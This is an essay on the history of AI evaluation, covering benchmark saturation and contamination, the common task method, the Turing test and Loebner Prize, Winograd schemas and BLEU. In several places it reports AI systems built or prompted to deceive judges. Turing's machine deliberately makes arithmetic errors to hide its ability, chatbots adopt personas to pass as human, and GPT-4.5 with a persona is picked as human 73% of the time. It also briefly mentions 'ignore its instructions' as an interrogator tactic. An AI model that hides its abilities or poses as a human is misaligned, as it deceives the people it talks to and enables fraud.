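# How AI evaluations stopped working and what replaced them

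## What a benchmark is and how shared test sets became standard

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do. Since the late 1980s, most evaluations have been benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmark results influence which papers conferences accept and which projects get funded, and companies publish them when they release new models. Researchers have repeatedly had to abandon benchmarks because programs passed them without the ability the designers meant to test, because scores stopped matching human judgement, or because the best systems all scored the same. The evaluations that replaced them had their own weaknesses.

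### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has four parts: tasks, a metric (the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number), something to compare the number with, and a claim somebody wants the number to support. When a whole field shares all four, it has a measurement paradigm.

MNIST, one of the best-known datasets in machine learning, is a simple example. Each task is a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, and the system has to name the digit, from 0 to 9. The metric is accuracy, the share of images named correctly. The comparison is a public leaderboard of other systems' accuracy, and the claim is that a high-scoring system can read handwritten digits. Computing the metric requires reference answers (here, the correct digit for each image) and a grader. For MNIST, the grader is a program that checks whether the system's answer matches the correct digit. In other evaluations,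 it may be a person or a second model.

The claim needs the most defending. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks with intelligence tests. An intelligence test yields a count of right answers, and it takes further assumptions to get from the count to a person's general ability, and more again to decide whom to hire. For a benchmark the first step is statistical. The error that researchers observe on n test items is

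R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its reference answer, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What they want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the items that could have come from the same source. The observed error is a sound estimate of the expected one if the test data are independent of the model, if the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do.

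Several of the ways in which benchmarks fail are easiest to understand against this background.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer show which is better. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images. Chance alone can move that count by three or four in either direction, so a system with 16 mistakes may be just as good. The ceiling can also be well below 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best system of 2021 had 91% accuracy on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and that another year of work added 0.1 percentage points.

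Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It breaks the first condition because a model that has memorised the answers can score well and still fail on new questions.

A shortcut is a pattern in the test data that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Shortcuts are harder to detect, because all three conditions can still hold. Suppose that every 7 in a digit collection came from one clerk with a thick pen. A model could find the sevens by measuring ink. It would do as well on unseen images from that collection as on its training images, because the clerk wrote those sevens too, but it would fail on sevens written by anyone else.

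Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three inferences that people tend to treat as one: from a model's score to its performance on new images of the same kind, then to its performance on other image-classification problems, and then to progress on image classification in general. Each inference needs its own evidence, and the statistical conditions cover only the first.

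A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks under stated conditions. It helps less with validity than one might expect. Stanford HAI reported that the top system in a contest on answering questions about pictures scored 84.3%, against a human baseline of about 80%, but this comparison covers only the pictures and questions in that contest. In the same article, Vanessa Parli, who helped oversee the survey of about fifty benchmarks on which it was based, said that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks and still gave its users wrong answers.

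These problems get worse when a score matters. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A test score is good evidence of ability as long as the easiest way to raise it is to build a better system. Once grants and publications depend on the score, developers will try whatever raises it, and some methods, such as practising on questions like the ones in the test or exploiting a quirk of the metric, don't improve the ability. This can happen even when nobody cheats, because a team that builds a hundred versions of a system and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to keep a version that was lucky on those particular items.

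### ALPAC and Pierce

AI research had few shared benchmarks in its first thirty years. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the period from archives and 45 interviews. The main American funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at first called ARPA), whose early computing director, J. C. R. Licklider, believed in funding people rather than projects. Researchers showed what their programs could do on puzzles and toy worlds, and hoped that the methods would scale up. Many of the agency's managers could not judge the work on technical grounds. Koch and Peterson quote an official history that describes how managers as late as the 1980s gauged progress from the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at grantees' presentations.

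Machine translation shows what was wrong with this. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into clean English, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." Ten years later, the three government agencies funding this kind of research wanted to know what it had achieved, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce, a Bell Labs executive.

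ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave a bleak assessment of machine translation. It printed four recent systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology, one of which called the guinea pigs "maritime piglets". The sentences from 1954 were more readable, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". It also cited a test by the American Institutes for Research, in which people who read raw machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could repair the output, but there was no shortage of human translators, and they cost less. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translations.

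One of the committee's complaints was that the government had no reliable way to tell a good translation from a bad one, and so could not say what a translation was worth. The committee put practical methods for evaluating translations first on its list of ways to improve translation.

ALPAC's evidence had flaws. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a demonstration program that could handle only a restricted set of sentences. Hutchins also argues that the government spent nearer $12–13 million on American research on translation proper, not the $20 million usually cited. The field also declined more gradually than in the usual account, in which the report killed it overnight. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had already been cutting their translation budgets for four or five years.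 Hutchins adds that Georgetown had received nothing since 1963, while projects at Wayne State and Texas ran until 1972 and 1975. Still, substantial American funding for machine translation did not return for about twenty years.

In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Writing without a committee this time, he was blunter. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, quotes the letter at length. Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and thought that its workers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment", because a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything that the next researcher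 could use.

Pierce also had a scientific objection, which Furui (2015) summarises in *Whither Speech Recognition?* Listeners hear only part of what reaches them and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a general speech typewriter would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker.

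Bell Labs stopped its speech research for some years. Liberman judges the letter even more damaging than the ALPAC report, because outside IBM most American groups retreated to small vocabularies or left the field. One large exception was a six-year project on speech understanding that ARPA began in 1971. It was declared a success because it had "met its goals". Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, was unimpressed because the test sentences came from an artificial grammar with a perplexity of 2. Roughly, this means that the recogniser had to choose between two equally likely words at each point. IBM's artificial grammar at the time had a perplexity of about 7. Jelinek was hardly a neutral witness, since he led the IBM group, which attended the project's meetings without competing. Still, the episode shows that a numerical goal imposes little discipline if people can meet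 it on an easy task.

### The common task method

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, its managers needed a programme that could withstand Pierce's criticisms, so they adopted the common task method. Histories disagree about whom to credit. Koch and Peterson credit the DARPA manager Allen Sears with the idea, in 1985, and his colleague Charles Wayne with the first contest, in 1987. In Liberman's account, Wayne adopted a way of working that Jelinek's group had already established at IBM.

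The sponsor chose a task, gave every team the same recordings and transcripts to train on, and held back a second set of recordings. Once the teams had built their systems, they ran them on the hidden recordings and submitted the resulting transcripts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with no entry of its own, scored them all using a metric everyone had agreed on beforehand. The teams then had to explain how their systems worked.

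For speech the metric was the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with the reference transcript and counts the fewest word changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. If someone says "please show all the ships in port" and the system prints "show all the chips in the port", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or about 43%.

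The first contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University brought a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN brought a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recorded speech how probable different sequences of sounds and words are. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won again, by a wide margin. Koch and Peterson regard this as the moment when benchmarking became more than an accounting device for funders, since it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. (Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) has the 1987 contest helping to bring on the funding slump known as the AI winter. In Koch and Peterson's chronology the slump came out of the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-coded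 rules, and it was the slump that gave DARPA its opening.)

The method helped funders because a manager who knew nothing about acoustics could see whether the error rate was falling and show the curve to whoever controlled the budget. Liberman calls the approach almost immune to glamour and deceit, and credits it with sustaining funding through decades when the field had no commercial hit. Researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, but people who had resented an official test twice a year were later scoring their own systems every hour. Small improvements accumulated, and by 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were usable in many applications without any major breakthrough, although Pierce had expected the science to come first.

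DARPA extended the method from speech to text retrieval, summarisation and translation. In machine learning, David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how training on one part of a dataset and testing on the other became central to the field. The most celebrated result so far came from biology, where a long-running benchmark for predicting protein structures showed that the models that won John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in 2024 outperformed others.

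NIST had kept its test recordings hidden until the contest, but anyone could download the public datasets' test items together with the answers. Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet when statisticians would have kept them locked away. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because by the statisticians' rules they should have failed, and for a long time they did not. But open test sets removed the main safeguard against contamination and let thousands of teams tune their systems against the same items.

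According to Koch and Peterson, a record result on a benchmark came to matter more than a new theory for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues. Papers in the 1990s had often plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, which favored methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced these plots with tables that reported only accuracy. In a sample of 90,000 papers, the number on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, while the number on rival methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarking, since the safest way to set a record is to modify the method that holds the current one. They also point to graphics chips and much larger datasets, and their publication counts cannot separate these causes.

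The common task method never addressed whether the agreed number tracks the ability that people want. Orr and Kang (2024) complain in *AI as a Sport* that benchmark designers often assemble their datasets by arbitrary processes that miss much of the task. The metric can miss as much as the data. Word error rate counts every word equally, which the researchers who adopted it knew was crude. In the sentence about the ships, dropping "please" counts as one error, and so does transcribing "ships" as "chips", though only the second mistake would matter to a harbour master. This was tolerable for dictation, because there is usually one correct transcript and a system with fewer wrong words is nearly always better. A sentence has no single correct translation, so BLEU, the automatic metric that translation researchers eventually adopted, only compared a system's wording with a few human examples.

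## The Turing test, the Loebner Prize and the Winograd schemas

DARPA's speech contests scored systems against one correct transcript for each recording, but an intelligent conversation has no such reference answer. The Turing test, the best-known early proposal for evaluating machine intelligence, relied on a human grader instead. It was proposed almost forty years before the DARPA contests.

### The imitation game

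In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. His new question was based on a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when the man played.

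Later in the paper, Turing has a man play against the machine. Most people who have run the test since have left gender out. In the usual version, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

Typing kept the machine's body and voice out of the contest, and free questioning let the interrogator bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The imagined witness thinks for thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to hide its accuracy, which would otherwise give it away.

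Turing accepted that a machine could think and still fail the test because it thought differently from a person, so he treated success as evidence of thinking but didn't treat failure as evidence against it. He also had a demanding conversation in mind. In one example, an examiner asks a poet why "a summer's day" in their sonnet shouldn't be "a winter's day". The poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the poet objects that people mean a typical winter's day.

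Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. His criterion instead compared the machine with the man in the original game, but he never said how often the man would win.

### The Loebner Prize

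Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, planned to write an AI program and realised that if it could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He founded an annual contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, and set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had been one of the referees, described that first contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

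The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass, so they made the test easier. The judges had to keep each conversation to a single topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computer science. Six programs entered. Equipment failures cut the human participants from four to two, and press deadlines cut the conversations from fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked all eight participants from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for programs and those they took for people.

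On average, the judges ranked the two people as the most human, but five of the ten judges thought the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, was a person. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them reasoned that no human would know so much about him.

Weintraub's program was simple. Like ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot from the mid-1960s, it reacted to keywords and returned the judges' own sentences with the pronouns swapped, often ungrammatically. Its advantage was its topic, "whimsical conversation". Any nonsense could pass for whimsy, so no reply could expose it. Shieber compared the trick to PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. Psychiatrists who read transcripts couldn't tell PARRY from real patients, who also tend to give unresponsive answers. After the contest, Shieber asked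 Weintraub how a judge might have caught the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if it came back later, or repeating questions, but the rules forbade both.

Shieber's main criticism was that a prize helps only if its purpose is clear and the task lies just beyond current technology. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber then imagined that an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight had been founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Because the next contest is only a year away, everybody else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the organisers announce that there has been little progress. Meanwhile, people studying anatomy and the flight of birds have been learning things that the contest cannot measure. Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 event, similarly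 concluded from it that little had changed since ELIZA.

Shieber extended the argument to any test of behaviour that current programs could pass. He wrote that entrants in DARPA's language-understanding contests were drifting towards keyword-spotting and templates. He proposed that a committee reward promising ideas instead, on the model of the Nobel Prizes. That would have restored the dependence on expert opinion that the common task method was designed to remove.

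Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that a reliable annual prize would give contestants time for long-term work, and that weak early winners would encourage others to enter. He added that research on springs might have paid off too, for instance by making coach travel more comfortable. His first purpose had been to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never formally tried. This is the best part of his reply, since the contest did reveal a good deal about how judges behave. But the results went against his point about long-term work. The number of programs fell to three in 1992, and Weintraub won that year and twice more by 1995.

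In 1995 the organisers lifted the restrictions on conversation and recruited judges from the computer industry, and the programs did considerably worse. Hutchens, who won the following year, reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1996) that he gave himself a month to prepare, to show that the contest was futile, and began by reading the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He found that word-for-word repetition most often exposed a program, and that long replies seemed more human than short ones. His program, HeX, first looked for a prepared answer that matched the judge's keywords. If it found none, it checked for common traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke. Next it tried a text generator that chained words together by probability, and after that it fell back on hundreds of templates for changing the subject.

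Other entrants had looked for ways to narrow the conversation. Thomas Whalen gave his program the character of a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so never saw prime-time television. Another contestant's program typed so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. Although the test had no fixed questions, judges tended to ask similar things, so reading the old transcripts was nearly as useful as seeing the questions in advance.

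In Salon (2003), Loebner asked critics how the contest differed from the exercise Turing had described, now that the "horrible rule" about topics was gone. Its rules differed very little from Turing's. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that nobody ever won the grand prize and that the contest ended in 2020.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each did five rounds, and in each round they held five-minute conversations with a person and one of five programs at the same time, which made 300 conversations. Ten of the 30 judges mistook a program called Eugene Goostman for the human. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a computer had passed for the first time, using the criterion that a program passes if people mistake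 it for a human more than 30% of the time.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this threshold was only a forecast Turing had made, which others later treated as a pass mark. If nine judges had been wrong instead of ten, the rate would have been exactly 30% and the program would have failed. With thirty judges, chance alone can easily move the count by two or three.

Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, while the human participants had instructions to be themselves. Vladimir Veselov, its main developer, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Aaronson's *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* includes a transcript of a chat with the public version, which may have been older than the one in the contest. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox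 was bigger than Mount Everest, the program said it would think about it later and asked where he was from. It guessed that camels and ants both had three legs. Bennie Mols, a science writer who had been one of the judges, asked in Communications of the ACM whether a program should be allowed to play a child at all.

Kevin Warwick, who ran the event, later said that the program's joking replies and humanlike errors had deceived the judges, according to Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges*. Weintraub had found the same loophole in 1991: a program that can't converse has a good chance of fooling judges who expect a bad conversation.

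### A replacement without judges

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed an alternative to Turing's test, one that charm could not influence. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguous reference, usually a pronoun, whose meaning changes with those words. The name honours Terry Winograd, whose work on language in the early 1970s supplied the first example.

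One pair in the challenge's collection begins "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too". "It" is the trophy if the last word is "large" and the suitcase if the last word is "small". People see this at once because they know that a thing has to be smaller than its container. A program has to choose between two answers, a second program can mark the choice, and guessing yields about 50%. The program can't improve its score by fooling a judge or adopting a persona.

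The organisers' page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, describes a good schema as so easy for people that they may not notice the ambiguity. Simple facts about which words go together should not be enough to resolve it. "The dog chewed the slipper because it was hungry" would be useless, since slippers are never hungry, whereas trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. A schema should also be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text gives the answer. Pairing helps because the two sentences about the trophy differ only in the last word, so a program that picks "trophy" because of its position, or because it is more common in such sentences, will pick it both times and get exactly one right.

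Goostman's success drew more attention to the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of several alternatives that researchers discussed at a 2015 workshop called Beyond the Turing Test. The organisers held a contest in 2016. The best entry, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58%. Under the rules, nobody won a prize and there was no second round. Loebner insisted on a winner every year, so under his rules the best entry would have received a prize.

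*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection to 2018, when a system answered 57.1% correctly. A year later RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, reached 90.1% after further training on similar problems. The designers had expected simple text statistics to fail, such as how often "small" appears near "suitcase". A model like RoBERTa uses every word in the sentence, along with patterns from far more text than anybody could search by hand. Researchers disagreed about whether that amounted to common sense.

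### WinoGrande

The original schemas were too few to show whether such models understood the sentences or had found shortcuts. In 2019 *WinoGrande*, by Sakaguchi and colleagues, introduced about 44,000 new problems that replaced the pronoun with a blank and offered two ways to fill it. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), online workers wrote the sentences, taking random topics from a how-to website so that they wouldn't all write about the same things. Other workers then checked that people found the sentences unambiguous.

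That left the biases that no reader would notice in a single sentence, such as a slight tendency for the right answer to appear with certain words. To remove them, the team wrote a filtering algorithm called AfLite:

1. Use a version of RoBERTa to convert each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Train many very simple classifiers on random subsets of the problems, so that each learns to guess answers from the embeddings.
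3. Find the problems that more than 75% of the classifiers get right, and delete the easiest of them.
4. Repeat with the remaining problems.

A problem that simple classifiers can answer without reasoning probably contains a cue. The filter left 12,282 problems, of which 1,767 became the test set. *WinoWhat* (2025) recounts that people scored 94% and the best model 79.1%, at a time when models were scoring above 90% on the original schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that models might be getting the older problems right for the wrong reasons.

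The drop fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. AfLite used RoBERTa's own embeddings to decide what to delete, so the surviving problems were bound to be hard for RoBERTa and its relatives, including any that those models would have solved legitimately. Some of the WinoGrande problems also have no twin, so a program that always prefers the same noun no longer has to fail half the time. For those problems, the team had in effect replaced a safeguard that worked against any system with one that worked against the shortcuts a 2019 model could find.

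It remained difficult for only a few years. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing a few examples, and by then a specially trained system had reached 91.2%. A Winograd task also went into SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that systems had reached such scores despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. Two of the challenge's original designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the paper, so this was partly an admission that their own test had lacked construct validity. They had designed the schemas on the assumption that only common sense would solve them. That assumption covered all possible methods, including ones nobody had invented in 2012, so they had reason to revise it, though one could accuse them of moving the goalposts. Their conclusion was about the models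 of the time and doesn't settle what later ones can do.

### The three-party test in 2025

Language models revived Turing's test too. Most early studies used a simpler version, in which a participant talks to one partner and judges whether it is human. In the largest, an online game called Human or Not, people recognised bots only 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) returned to Turing's three-party version, which should be harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

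Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, as a replication, 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, and then said which was human. Some models received only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that did best. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were making an effort.

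The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

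Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person, meaning they pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. Both models with the persona met this standard in both groups. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real human almost three times out of four. They could reliably tell ELIZA from a person, so they weren't simply guessing.

By Turing's rules this is a pass, and a much stronger one than Goostman's. The interrogators could ask anything, the result held up in a second population, and nobody had scripted the answers. Jones and Bergen value the test because it is interactive and adversarial, unlike a fixed benchmark whose questions a model may have memorised. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of the Reading threshold among the Prolific participants, which shows how low that threshold was.

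The results in the same table are good reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. A persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability. GPT-4o, which can write working programs and discuss Shakespeare at length, did no better than ELIZA. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included any test of knowledge or reasoning. They most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something that an AI would know, the same reasoning that had worked against Cynthia Clay. The most effective strategies were saying something bizarre and telling the witness to ignore its instructions, both of which the 1991 rules would have banned as trickery.

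Using expert interrogators might not make this a good test of intelligence. A defender of the test could blame these faults on the interrogators and argue that experts with an hour to spare would ask Turing's kind of question, and such experts might well catch GPT-4.5. But they would look for anything that distinguishes a model from a person, including knowledge and speed that no person has, so a more capable model might be easier to catch. People who vote on chatbots' answers can at least reward a better answer, whereas an interrogator may count it against the witness.

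Jones and Bergen also claim, more narrowly, that the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Their data support this directly, at least for short conversations with strangers. This ability matters for fraud and misinformation, whose targets are seldom experts and don't usually know they may be talking to a machine.

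## Machine translation: BLEU and its successors

Thirty-five years after the ALPAC report, researchers still usually evaluated machine translations by asking people to judge them. Judges read each translated sentence and gave it separate marks for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept) and fluency (how well it read). This suited a funder who compared finished systems once a year, but it was too slow and expensive for developers. A round of judging could take months, and because the marks applied only to the translations the judges had read, a team that changed its program the next day had to pay for another round.

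In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic metric. They assumed that the best machine translation most resembles a professional's. Professionals translate a test set once, and a program can then compare any number of systems' translations with theirs in seconds. This gave machine translation the cheap, agreed-upon score that the common task method required, and NIST soon adopted it for its translation contests.

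### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program calculates a precision, pₙ: the share of the n-grams in the system's translation that also occur in the reference translation. It takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

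Here c is the length of the system's translation in words, and r is the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply them by 100 and talk about BLEU points.

Suppose the reference is "the minister will resign before the end of the month". If a system printed "the" ten times, every word of its output would appear in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs three times there, so p₁ is 3/10. The brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. A system that printed only "the end of the month" would have perfect precision at all four n-gram lengths, but with c = 5 and r = 10 the penalty is e^(−1), and the score falls to 0.37.

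Now compare two full translations:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister will not resign before the end of the month | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 0.70 |
| before the month is out the minister will step down | 6/10 | 4/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

The first translation means the opposite of the reference but gets an excellent score. The second is correct, but it shares no run of four words with the reference, so the product BLEU computes is zero. Even if BLEU counted only single words and pairs, the mistranslation would score 0.85 and the correct translation 0.52.

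Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU was unreliable on single sentences. They added up the matches over a whole test set, which makes zeros rare, and allowed several references to give paraphrases more chances to match. They expected the remaining errors to average out. To check, they asked ten judges who spoke only English and ten bilingual judges to rate a sample of English translations of Chinese news stories, produced by three commercial systems and two people. BLEU's scores for the five translators had a correlation of 0.99 with the English-only group's ratings and 0.96 with the bilingual group's. The test was lenient because there were only five translators and they differed greatly in quality.

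### The evidence against BLEU

The first critical studies of BLEU appeared in 2003, soon after the metric was introduced, according to The Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*. They found that BLEU agreed with human judgments only in particular settings. The best-known critique, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006), argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

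They argued, in part, that BLEU hardly constrains word order. In the correct translation above, the matching runs are "before the month" and "the minister will", and the other four words match nothing. These six pieces can go in any of 720 orders without losing a match. For example, "Down the minister will out before the month step is" has as many matches as the correct translation.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also described two real cases in which BLEU disagreed with human judges. In NIST's 2005 contest for translation from Arabic into English, the entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. People had edited that entry's machine output, so it read well but its wording was unlike the reference translations. When the analysis included this entry, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in the judges' adequacy marks. The second case was Systran, a program built from hand-written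 rules, which judges rated much more highly than its BLEU score predicted. Statistical systems learned their phrasing from human translations much like the references, which raised their BLEU scores. BLEU was therefore safest for comparing two versions of the same program. It was misleading when somebody tried a new approach, because research that improved translations without raising BLEU could look like a failure.

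Even the high correlations that supporters cited were weaker evidence than they seemed. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outliers often produce them. If people score four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric scores the same systems 32, 33, 30 and 31, the correlation is −0.6, so reversing the metric's ranking would make it more accurate. Adding one terrible system, which people score 40 and the metric scores 10, raises the correlation to 0.99. The metric still ranks the good systems just as badly, and those are the ones that developers need to compare.

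Much of this evidence came from WMT, an annual event that began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. Teams translate the same new texts, people rate the results, and a separate contest measures how closely automatic metrics agree with those ratings. BLEU did badly there so often that the organisers gave their 2022 report the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) estimated that a system needs a BLEU lead of about 3 points for an 80% chance that people will also find a significant difference. Researchers had commonly treated half a point as an improvement.

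### The dispute over human parity

All these studies used human ratings as the standard, and in 2018 that standard also came into question. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft announced that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had rated translations of separate sentences from WMT's 2017 news test on a scale from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the machine's translations and those of the professionals' translations. This definition is precise, but careless or unskilled raters make parity easier to reach, because their noisy ratings hide real differences.

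Microsoft published its translations, so others could test the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and a human one. Some saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. On adequacy, they preferred the machine for 50% of the sentences and the human for 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. On fluency, they preferred the human version for both sentences and articles. Some mistakes show up only across sentences. For instance, the system translated one app's name in three different ways, each of which looked acceptable by itself.

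*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified another problem. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences came from English articles that somebody had translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and easier to translate back into English. Raters found no significant difference between the machine and human translations of those sentences, but they rated the human translations clearly better for sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a wider gap than non-experts did.

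Microsoft's result held for crowd workers rating isolated sentences, but it didn't support the claim about professional translation. WMT changed its tests in response. All its recent source texts were originally written in the source language, and annotators see each paragraph within its document.

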